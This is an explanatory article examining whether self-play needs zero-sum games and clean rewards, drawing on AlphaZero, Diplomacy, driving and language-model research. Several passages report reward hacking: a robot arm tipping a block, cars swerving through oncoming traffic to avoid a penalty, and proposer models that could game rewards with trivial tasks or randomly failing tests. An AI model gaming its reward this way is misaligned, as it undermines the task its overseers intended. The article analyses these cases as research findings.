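# The argument that self-play only works in zero-sum games with clean rewards

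## What self-play is and what the argument says

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play against itself. In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which played Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Both programs became superhuman without studying human games. Many people wondered whether the same method could produce superhuman programmers, scientists or AI researchers. Sceptics often answer that it could not, because board games are contests with exact scores and most work is not. Whether they are right matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

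### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, summarized the idea in an MIT lecture, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*: try something, "see if you like it, and if you do, do more of that".

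Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system's opponent, partner or task-setter is a copy or earlier version of itself. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly this way, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, did the same for backgammon, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Part of the appeal of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the learner. Also, a system that learns by imitating examples can only be as good as the examples, whereas in self-play "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better", as OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explained after the company's bot had beaten top professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game.

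In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In chess, a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the two players' scores always add up to zero. In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together, so they can benefit from cooperating. A contract negotiation between two firms is general-sum, because a good deal may leave both better off and a breakdown may hurt both.

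The last term, clean reward, means a score that is exact, easy to compute and hard to raise without doing the task. Many rewards look clean until a system trains on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) collects examples. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for the lifting stage was based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

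### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a design centred on a neural network with parameters θ. The network takes a board position as input and outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each move, and a single number v, which estimates how the game will end from that position. At the start θ is random, so both outputs are worthless.

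Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game. The search favours moves that it has rarely visited, that have a high probability in **p**, and that have led to positions with a high v. The program then converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than **p**, which is only a first guess, because they come from looking ahead. The program picks its move from **π** and does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules then determine the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

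Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If v was 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes v upwards. The term −**π** · log **p** penalises first guesses that differ from what the search found. If the network rated two moves as equally good and the search favoured one of them 90 to 10, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.33 as **p** moves to 90 to 10. The remaining term, with its constant c, discourages very large parameters, a standard precaution against fitting noise.

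The updated network then plays the next games. Its better guesses improve the search, and the network is trained to match the results of that search. AlphaZero always uses the latest parameters, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a new version generated training games only after beating the best earlier version by a margin of 55%.

This design gives the learner something to learn from at every move, so it does not have to wait for the final result. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, contrasted this with language models in a May 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that the simplest reinforcement learning for a language model has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens (word fragments) led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search proposes a better action at every move.

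After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches against the strongest specialised programs. Silver and colleagues report that it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

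Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate practice games. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, according to The New Yorker (2019), which is more than 1,300 a second.

### The argument, premise by premise

Sceptics point out that this loop relies heavily on the nature of board games. A single number v can serve both players because whatever is good for one is equally bad for the other. The outcome z is trivial to compute and indisputable. The search can look ahead because the rules determine which position follows each move. The full argument is as follows.

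1. The games that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero mastered are zero-sum.
2. Their reward is clean.
3. A computer can simulate their world perfectly, and so can generate as much experience as training needs.
4. Real work, AI research included, has none of these features.
5. So the results do not transfer to real work.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion depends on an often unstated assumption that self-play *needs* the three features. They might only make it easier. Irpan took this milder view. He listed properties that the successes of deep reinforcement learning had in common, including near-unlimited experience, competitive self-play and a clean, "ungameable" reward, and said that none of them was required but that having more of them was better.

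"Transfer" can refer to the training method, meaning that researchers can use the same method to train a new system in a new domain, or to the learned skill, meaning that a system that became good at one task does better at another.

AlphaZero is evidence only of the former. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and nearly the same settings for all three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess never learned Go.

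An example of skill transfer comes from 2017, when OpenAI trained simulated robots to wrestle each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI Agents Can Learn New Physical Skills On Their Own*, one agent that had learned to push against an opponent also stayed on its feet in a simulated wind that knocked another agent over. At first, though, skills did not transfer within the same game, because the agents had tailored their play so closely to one opponent that they failed against any other. OpenAI had to train them against a varied set of opponents.

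The numbered argument is mainly about self-play as a method. A sceptic could accept that self-play might work in software engineering, for example, and still doubt that the resulting skill would carry over to research. That doubt is a separate objection and needs its own evidence.

### Who has said what

In 2017 OpenAI wrote in *Competitive Self Play* that the wrestling experiments and the Dota 2 bot had made it more confident that self-play would be "a core part" of powerful AI in the future. Sutskever, a leading advocate of self-play, told Quanta Magazine early in 2018 that in self-play "you can never rest, you must always improve", and he suggested that dialogue systems might learn by talking to themselves. He expected self-play and other ways of using very large amounts of computing power to become increasingly important.

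The same Quanta Magazine article contains several classic statements of doubt. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily", since games are "a very, very unusual thing". He pointed to problems with the reward, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose objective was to engage people on Twitter and which, by his account, learned that racist insults were the best way to do so. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics, she said, but it misses the details of touching surfaces, so screwing on a bottle cap takes real-world practice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, likewise saw "a huge difference" between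 a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially where reality is complex.

Sutskever acknowledged these difficulties in his MIT lecture. He said that a simulator could never match the real world perfectly unless it was "insanely slow", and that reinforcement learning assumes the environment supplies a reward, whereas people have to work out from their own observations how well they are doing. He thought there were ways around the simulation problem, such as randomly varying the simulated friction and masses so that the system learns to adapt to whatever physics it encounters.

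The doubts soon reached a wider public. Mind Matters (2021), a news site sceptical of claims about AI, reprinted Quanta's passage on cars and robot arms with the remark that "the map is not the territory". It also cited IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed in medicine.

The zero-sum property hardly appears in these early statements. Irpan came closest when he restricted the term "self-play" to competitive games and observed that this setting had so far been the most stable. Noam Brown later made the property central to the argument. In the 2018 Quanta article, as a doctoral student who had helped build a superhuman poker program, he had worried instead about the hidden information in most real-world dealings. In June 2025, by then a researcher at OpenAI, he set out the newer case in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

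Brown argued that self-play is harder to apply to language models than to Go, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In his analogy, AlphaGo learned from human games, then gained strength from search, and self-play later took its successors far beyond human level. Language models have learned from human text and gained strength from long reasoning, so self-play looks like the missing last step. But in two-player zero-sum games, self-play converges to a minimax equilibrium, a pair of strategies that each secure the best result their player can guarantee against any opponent. Outside such games, he argued, people no longer want that defensive way of playing, and it becomes hard to say what the system should optimise. For instance, a model rewarded for stumping another can simply ask for 30-digit multiplications.

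In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, gave reasons both for and against the argument. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, he was not persuaded that AlphaZero proves a machine can learn everything from experience alone, because Go is so "simple, closed" an environment that he found it difficult to see a counterpart in messy reality. Later that month he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a bit of a misstep", and that he had always wanted a system that could do knowledge work, as an accountant does. But in the same conversation he called self-play "extremely powerful" and compared it to the competition that drives evolution. He had seen no convincing equivalent for language models but expected one to come, perhaps with one model inventing ever harder problems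 for another to solve.

A month later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that self-play had attracted him because it creates models from computing power alone, without data. That is attractive to anyone who thinks data will run out. He now considered the older form, in which agents compete with one another, "too narrow" because it is good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He added that self-play was being used in related adversarial set-ups, such as debate between models, or a prover that writes a solution while a verifier checks it for mistakes.

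These statements support two versions of the argument, which people easily confuse. The strong version is that self-play *only* works in zero-sum games with clean rewards. None of the researchers quoted here says quite that. Sutskever uses "only" to limit the skills that competition between agents can teach, which leaves open what conditions self-play requires. The weaker version is that self-play will be harder to use elsewhere, and Brown settled on this one. He started to say that the AlphaGo analogy "breaks down" outside two-player zero-sum games, then corrected himself, saying that it does not necessarily break down but "it's not going to be as easy as self-play was in AlphaGo".

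## What the zero-sum condition guarantees, and self-play without it

Brown's version of the argument relies on self-play converging to a minimax equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Only some learning algorithms converge this way, and self-play has also worked well in settings where nobody has proved a similar result.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose that two players choose their actions at the same time. A table of numbers, A, lists what the row player wins, and the column player therefore loses, for every pair of actions. The players may choose at random, so let x be the row player's probabilities for the different actions and y the column player's. The row player's expected winnings are xᵀAy, which is the average of the entries in A weighted by how likely each pair of actions is. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that

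max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy

On the left side, the row player commits to x, and the column player then picks the y that is worst for the row player. On the right side, the column player commits first. Von Neumann showed that committing first is no disadvantage as long as the players can randomise, so both sides equal the same number v, the value of the game. The row player therefore has a strategy that wins at least v on average against anyone, and the column player has one that loses at most v on average. Together these strategies form a minimax equilibrium. The result also applies to chess and Go if an "action" is a complete plan for every position that could arise, although the table would be far too large to write down.

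In rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the value is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. A player who does this won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown told Latent Space that an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker wins in the long run because opponents make mistakes, but that it may take less money from a weak player than a human expert would.

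### Why self-play can find the equilibrium

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. Some algorithms have vanishing regret, meaning their average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on, whatever the opponent does. If two copies of such an algorithm play each other, their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

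The proof is short. After many rounds, let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies and u the row player's average winnings. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then

max over x of xᵀAȳ ≤ u + ε

min over y of x̄ᵀAy ≥ u − ε

The upper line holds because no fixed strategy would have earned the row player more than ε extra. The lower line holds for the same reason, applied to the column player, whose average loss is also u. By the definition of v, the left side of the upper line is at least v, so u is at least v − ε. Combined with the lower line, this means x̄ wins at least v − 2ε against any opponent. Using the same u in both lines is the step that requires a zero-sum game.

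One such algorithm is regret matching, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's positive regret so far. It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of equilibrium, so halving ε quadruples this bound.

Other kinds of self-play lack this guarantee. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns the best reply to the version before it. If the first version plays rock, the next plays paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but the player makes no progress because it keeps cycling through the same three strategies.

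The average over this cycle matches the equilibrium, a third of each action, only by coincidence. If a win with rock counts double, the best replies stay the same and the cycle still spends a third of its time on each action, but the equilibrium becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. An opponent who always plays rock then wins an average of a third of a point per round against the even mix. In fictitious play, where each player replies to the opponent's whole history, the average play does converge to the equilibrium.

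Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee covers only the average strategy, and only for certain algorithms. It also assumes exact calculation. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method converges, but the proof leaves out the neural networks and other approximations that made the method usable.

### What changes when players can cooperate

Two cars meet on a road without markings, and each keeps to its left or its right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. This general-sum game has two sensible outcomes, both cars keeping left or both keeping right, and they are equally good.

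Self-play solves the game easily. Each pair of copies settles on a side, with either side equally likely, and every car then scores 1 with its own partner. But cars from different training runs have learned the same side only half the time, so they average 0.5 when they meet. More training does not help, because each car already plays perfectly with its partner and has no regret. The defensive strategy, tossing a coin, does not help either. It guarantees an average of 0.5 against any driver, but two cars that both use it still fail half the time.

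*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reports this split in a small simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations of existing traffic were enough to steer self-play to the matching convention, but far too few to learn good driving by imitation alone.

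### Diplomacy

The best-known evidence for the sceptics' premise comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The game is zero-sum, since the seven scores always add up to the same total. But two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, and winning without allies is very hard. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. One player can support another's attack, but only with an order that matches the attack exactly. The premise therefore has to specify two-player zero-sum games, because a zero-sum game with three or more players leaves room for cooperation.

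Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained an agent named DORA by self-play from scratch. In a two-player variant, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time, so even in this variant DORA was well short of equilibrium.

The seven-player version did much worse. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a strong program built on records of human games, scored 11%, while a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA evidently played well by its own conventions, which were not human ones and were not even shared between training runs. Two DORAs that differed only in their random starting point scored 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone among six copies of the other. This is the problem of the two cars in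 a much larger game. DORA still scored above average, at 23%, against a weaker program that imitated human moves.

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, repaired the problem by keeping self-play close to human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human games. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Their learning procedure then favoured policies π with a high value of

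u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score and D measures how far π departs from the human policy. A large λ keeps the agent close to human habits, while a small one lets it pursue points. In planning, the new agent, Diplodocus, assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ, but chose its own moves with a low one. In effect it predicted roughly human behaviour and then looked for a strong reply.

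The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. Among the 43 players with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA was large. Starting from human play was not enough by itself. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human moves. It scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, while the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%.

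### One negotiation game with three objectives

Diplomacy differs from Go in many ways besides the number of players, so a cleaner test would keep the game fixed and change only how far the players' interests conflict. Liao, Tomlin and Klein did this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), using Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players exchange messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which are worth at most 10 points in total, and both players get nothing if their final proposals do not match.

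The first player's reward was R₁ + λR₂ and the second's was R₂ + λR₁, where R₁ and R₂ are the points that the first and second players received for their items. This λ is unrelated to the one in Diplodocus. Setting λ to 1 makes the game fully cooperative, 0 gives the original game, and −1 makes it zero-sum. For each setting, two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also paid people to play the cooperative and original versions with the models.

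| Objective | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 8.7 |
| Original (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Zero-sum (λ = −1) | always 0 | not measured; about 95% of trial games ended without a deal |

The zero-sum objective, which theory favours, produced the smallest gains. The model learned to reach deals with its own copy but did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger model. Liao and colleagues traced the failure to a learned habit of submitting the items that the *other* player should receive, which works only if the partner makes the same mistake.

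This result is only weak evidence against zero-sum games in general. With λ = −1, any deal that gives one player 3 points takes 3 from the other, so the losing side would do better to refuse. That leaves few successful deals to learn from. The theorem also requires a training method with vanishing regret, and training a model to imitate its better games does not have that property.

The gains in the other two versions are better evidence, because they carried over to people. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. In the original version, training raised this to 96.4%, and the trained model reached agreement in 76.5% of games with human partners. But when Liao and colleagues counted only the games that ended in a deal, scores with humans no longer rose with training. The model had learned through self-play to follow the rules and close a deal, but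 there was little sign that it bargained better. GPT-3.5 also already knew English, a convention that self-play from scratch would almost certainly not have produced.

### Learning to drive in simulated traffic

Driving is harder for the sceptics to explain. It is a general-sum game, because drivers compete for the same gap but all lose in a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, describes a driving policy trained without human data. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran thousands of worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. A single neural network controlled all of them. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

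The team then tested the policy, without further training, on three outside benchmarks, two of which use scenarios from recorded real traffic. It beat the best previous system on each, including systems built for that benchmark. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate simulation where every vehicle was a copy of the policy set to drive safely, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. The benchmark results matter more here because they show that skill from self-play can carry over, in a general-sum setting, to traffic that isn't made up of copies.

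These cars avoided useless private conventions partly because the designers had written many conventions into the reward. Agents earned reward for reaching their goals and for staying centred in their lane and aligned with it, and lost it for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. Because the map had lanes and the reward favoured following them, the agents did not have to settle on a side of the road through self-play. The designers also gave each agent different weights on these terms and hid them from the others, so every agent had to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers.

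Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and consider the approach laborious and brittle. They tried a much simpler reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among replayed human drivers, a car trained with this reward by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding a penalty for departing from human driving, as in Diplodocus, cut this to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data. The rate was 1.6% for a leading imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. The replayed drivers could not react to the car, so the test only roughly represents real traffic. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the skill comes from self-play, and that a very small amount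 of human data can be enough to teach the conventions.

The results of self-play can depend heavily on the details of the setup, as an attempt to build on Gigaflow shows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar but smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their best policy scored 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, against 93 for Gigaflow. Some cars avoided the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light by swerving around it through the oncoming lane. In 63 staged encounters at junctions there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time, so the cars had learned to coordinate with one another without learning the human rule that the side road gives way. The much shorter training may explain some of this, and differences between the maps and the benchmark's rules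 explain more.

All of this work also relied on a fast simulator. The Apple team gave its policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown anything about physical roads. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on rendered images, but with a form of imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. The driving results are therefore evidence against the premise that self-play needs a zero-sum game, but they do little to weaken the premises about rewards and simulators.

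### StarCraft, and whether the condition is necessary or sufficient

Brown said in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* that when researchers tried to do without human data in the war video game StarCraft, as AlphaZero had in Go, it "didn't work out very well". A one-on-one StarCraft match is zero-sum and has a clear winner, so it should suit self-play as well as Go does. Brown attributed the poor results to the enormous number of possible actions. He thought a big enough network with enough training could in principle learn from nothing, but this had not proved practical.

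In StarCraft, human data mainly helps the learner find sensible moves among a vast number of bad ones. The learner doesn't need it to guess a partner's conventions, as it does in Diplomacy. Self-play can sometimes work without human data even when there are a huge number of possible actions. The two-player version of Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, and DORA mastered it from scratch by searching for better moves through small changes to ones it already rated highly.

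The mathematical guarantee holds in a two-player zero-sum game if the learners have vanishing regret and enough time. StarCraft indicates that meeting the two-player zero-sum condition is not enough to produce a strong system, and driving indicates that it is not necessary either. Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play also succeeded in six-player poker, which the theory does not cover.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, designers lose the assurance that a strategy effective against copies of the agent will also work with unfamiliar players. They have had to compensate with human data, a detailed reward or more varied partners. The loss matters more for a self-driving car, which has to share the road with people who have their own habits, than for a theorem prover, since a proof is valid whatever conventions other people follow.

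## Self-play in language models when answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a program can compute a clean reward, for example by comparing an answer with the known one, running a unit test or checking a formal proof. These are called verifiable rewards. Researchers trying to bring self-play to language models have therefore concentrated on these two fields.

### Reinforcement learning without an opponent

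In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the "Zero" in R1-Zero means DeepSeek used no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek took a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers.

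R1-Zero was not trained through self-play, since it had no opponent and worked on problems that people had compiled. One of the hosts of Latent Space nevertheless listed it next to AlphaZero as evidence that self-play beats human guidance. R1-Zero's success is evidence that reinforcement learning can work outside games, but it had a clean reward, so its success does not show that reinforcement learning can work without one.

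The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times. Each attempt earns a reward r and then receives an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 8 are right, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

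A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves, because the number it solves on every attempt grows. AlphaZero avoided this because its opponent improved along with it. A language model needs another source of problems at the right level of difficulty.

### A model that sets its own tasks

In proposer–solver self-play, a model fills two roles. As the proposer it sets tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. Zhao and colleagues built such a system for short computer programs. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the missing part:

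- given the program and the input, predict the output;
- given the program and the output, find an input that produces it;
- given examples of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The proposer does not need to know the right answer, because a Python interpreter finds it by running the code. The interpreter also rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

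Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, and the proposer earns

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

Leaving aside some extra penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the solver earns s on average. The two rewards therefore add up to 1 at every solve rate except zero, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum game unless the task is impossible. If it were zero-sum throughout, the proposer would do best by setting only impossible tasks. The exception at s = 0 removes that incentive, so self-play is useful here because the game is not entirely zero-sum.

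Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a seven-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. In coding, the self-play model scored 61.6, against 61.3 for the best rival. In mathematics it scored 39.1, well below the best rival's 45.8, so its overall lead came from being good at both subjects.

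The coding model's mathematics score also rose by 15.2 points, although the model never practised mathematics problems during self-play. Models that trained on coding problems selected by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models benefited more from self-play, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, self-play led to a score of 19.2, slightly below the 20.5 from training on human data.

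The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the self-play stage. All of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

### The multiplication objection

Brown objected that a proposer could ask for 30-digit multiplications, which are difficult but teach little. When the Latent Space hosts asked him what the objective should be instead, he replied that many people were thinking about it.

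The rule in *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer a reward of 0 for a multiplication that the solver never gets right. The reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for one that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, but only 0.5 for a more instructive task that it solves half the time. The proposer can therefore get a high reward for dull multiplications by shortening the numbers until the solver occasionally succeeds.

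The proposer cannot profit from extremely rare successes, however. If the solver's true chance of success is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is only about 0.07 when p is 0.01, and it peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a rescaled version of the rule and put the best target at around 0.2.

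Wei and colleagues also use long multiplication to illustrate what they call a "tunnel-vision challenger". As the solver improves, the proposer makes the numbers longer. The solver cannot learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length, so it eventually stops improving, while the proposer keeps earning the maximum reward. A proposer could do the same by combining an increasing number of moderately difficult problems into a single task.

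Brown was therefore right about the incentive, but the proposer's reward had little influence on the results of these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks and asking it for something different. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference when they rewarded the proposer for any valid task, whatever its solve rate. Much of the variety in the tasks apparently came from the instructions and from what the model already knew. This makes the objection less urgent, but it also suggests that the contest between the two roles matters less than it did in AlphaZero.

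### Planting and repairing bugs

Short Python puzzles are very different from real programming work. Wei and colleagues came closer to it by having a single 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta both plant and repair bugs in real codebases.

As the proposer, the model explores a codebase and finds out how to run its tests. It then removes code or undoes past changes so that some tests fail, and deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the bug. The solver receives the damaged code with the missing tests, and earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new bug, which gives the solver practice on the kind of mistakes programmers make.

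The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The researchers also trained the same model on the same codebases using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model outperformed this version throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and it had seen no such descriptions during self-play.

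A solver that practised only on bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one whose proposer kept inventing new ones. When Wei and colleagues' instructions simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less.

This is good evidence that self-play can work for a valuable real-world task, although the reward was still clean. The original code worked, so its tests could define a correct repair. There is no such check for deciding which feature to build or whether a design will be easy to maintain.

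The training run was also fairly short, at 150 steps, and Wei and colleagues doubt it would be wise to run it much longer. A proposer that can write tests could include one that fails at random, at whatever rate maximizes its reward, and the solver could then do nothing to improve its results. Banning random tests would not solve the problem, because the proposer could make the outcome depend on an arbitrary feature of the solver's code. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend tying the proposer to varied real code and keeping it close to its initial instructions. In Go, by contrast, designers want both players to exploit the rules as fully as they can.

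### Zero-sum games as practice for reasoning

Self-play on zero-sum games could also be useful outside games if the skills carried over. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, with a reward only for winning. They then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

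Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7%, so exposure to good play explains only part of the gain from self-play. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Against one of Google's Gemini models, the learner's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, which Liu, Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the win rate stayed close to 50% because the opponent kept improving.

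The gains were much smaller for models that had already received further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 gained 1.4. The games may mainly bring out habits these models already had, such as working through cases one by one.

It is also unclear how reliably the result can be repeated. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the method with the original code. Their SPIRAL model scored 45% on a set of 40 competition problems, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop amounts to only two answers, and Feng and colleagues were presenting a rival method, but the size of the gain still seems to vary a good deal between runs.

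Training on more than three games might help further. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new zero-sum games, while fixed code handled the scoring. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game for which the two versions gave different winners. This produced 26 new games. Together with the original three, they had 336 variants.

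The four-billion-parameter Qwen model then improved from 45.5 to 64.9 on a different set of 13 tests. But 17.0 of the 19.4 points came from imitating a larger model as it played against itself, and the smaller model's own self-play added only 2.4. Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems gave a score of 60.8, compared with 62.5 for imitating it on the full set of games and 60.6 on the original three. Li and colleagues report that the benefit grew with the number of families of games, but going from 3 to 29 added only about two points.

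### Collapse and loss of variety

Training can also go wrong in ways that have no close parallel in AlphaZero. In SPIRAL, both players share one network, and one role may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first. When Liu, Yu and colleagues did not correct for this, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its test scores fell.

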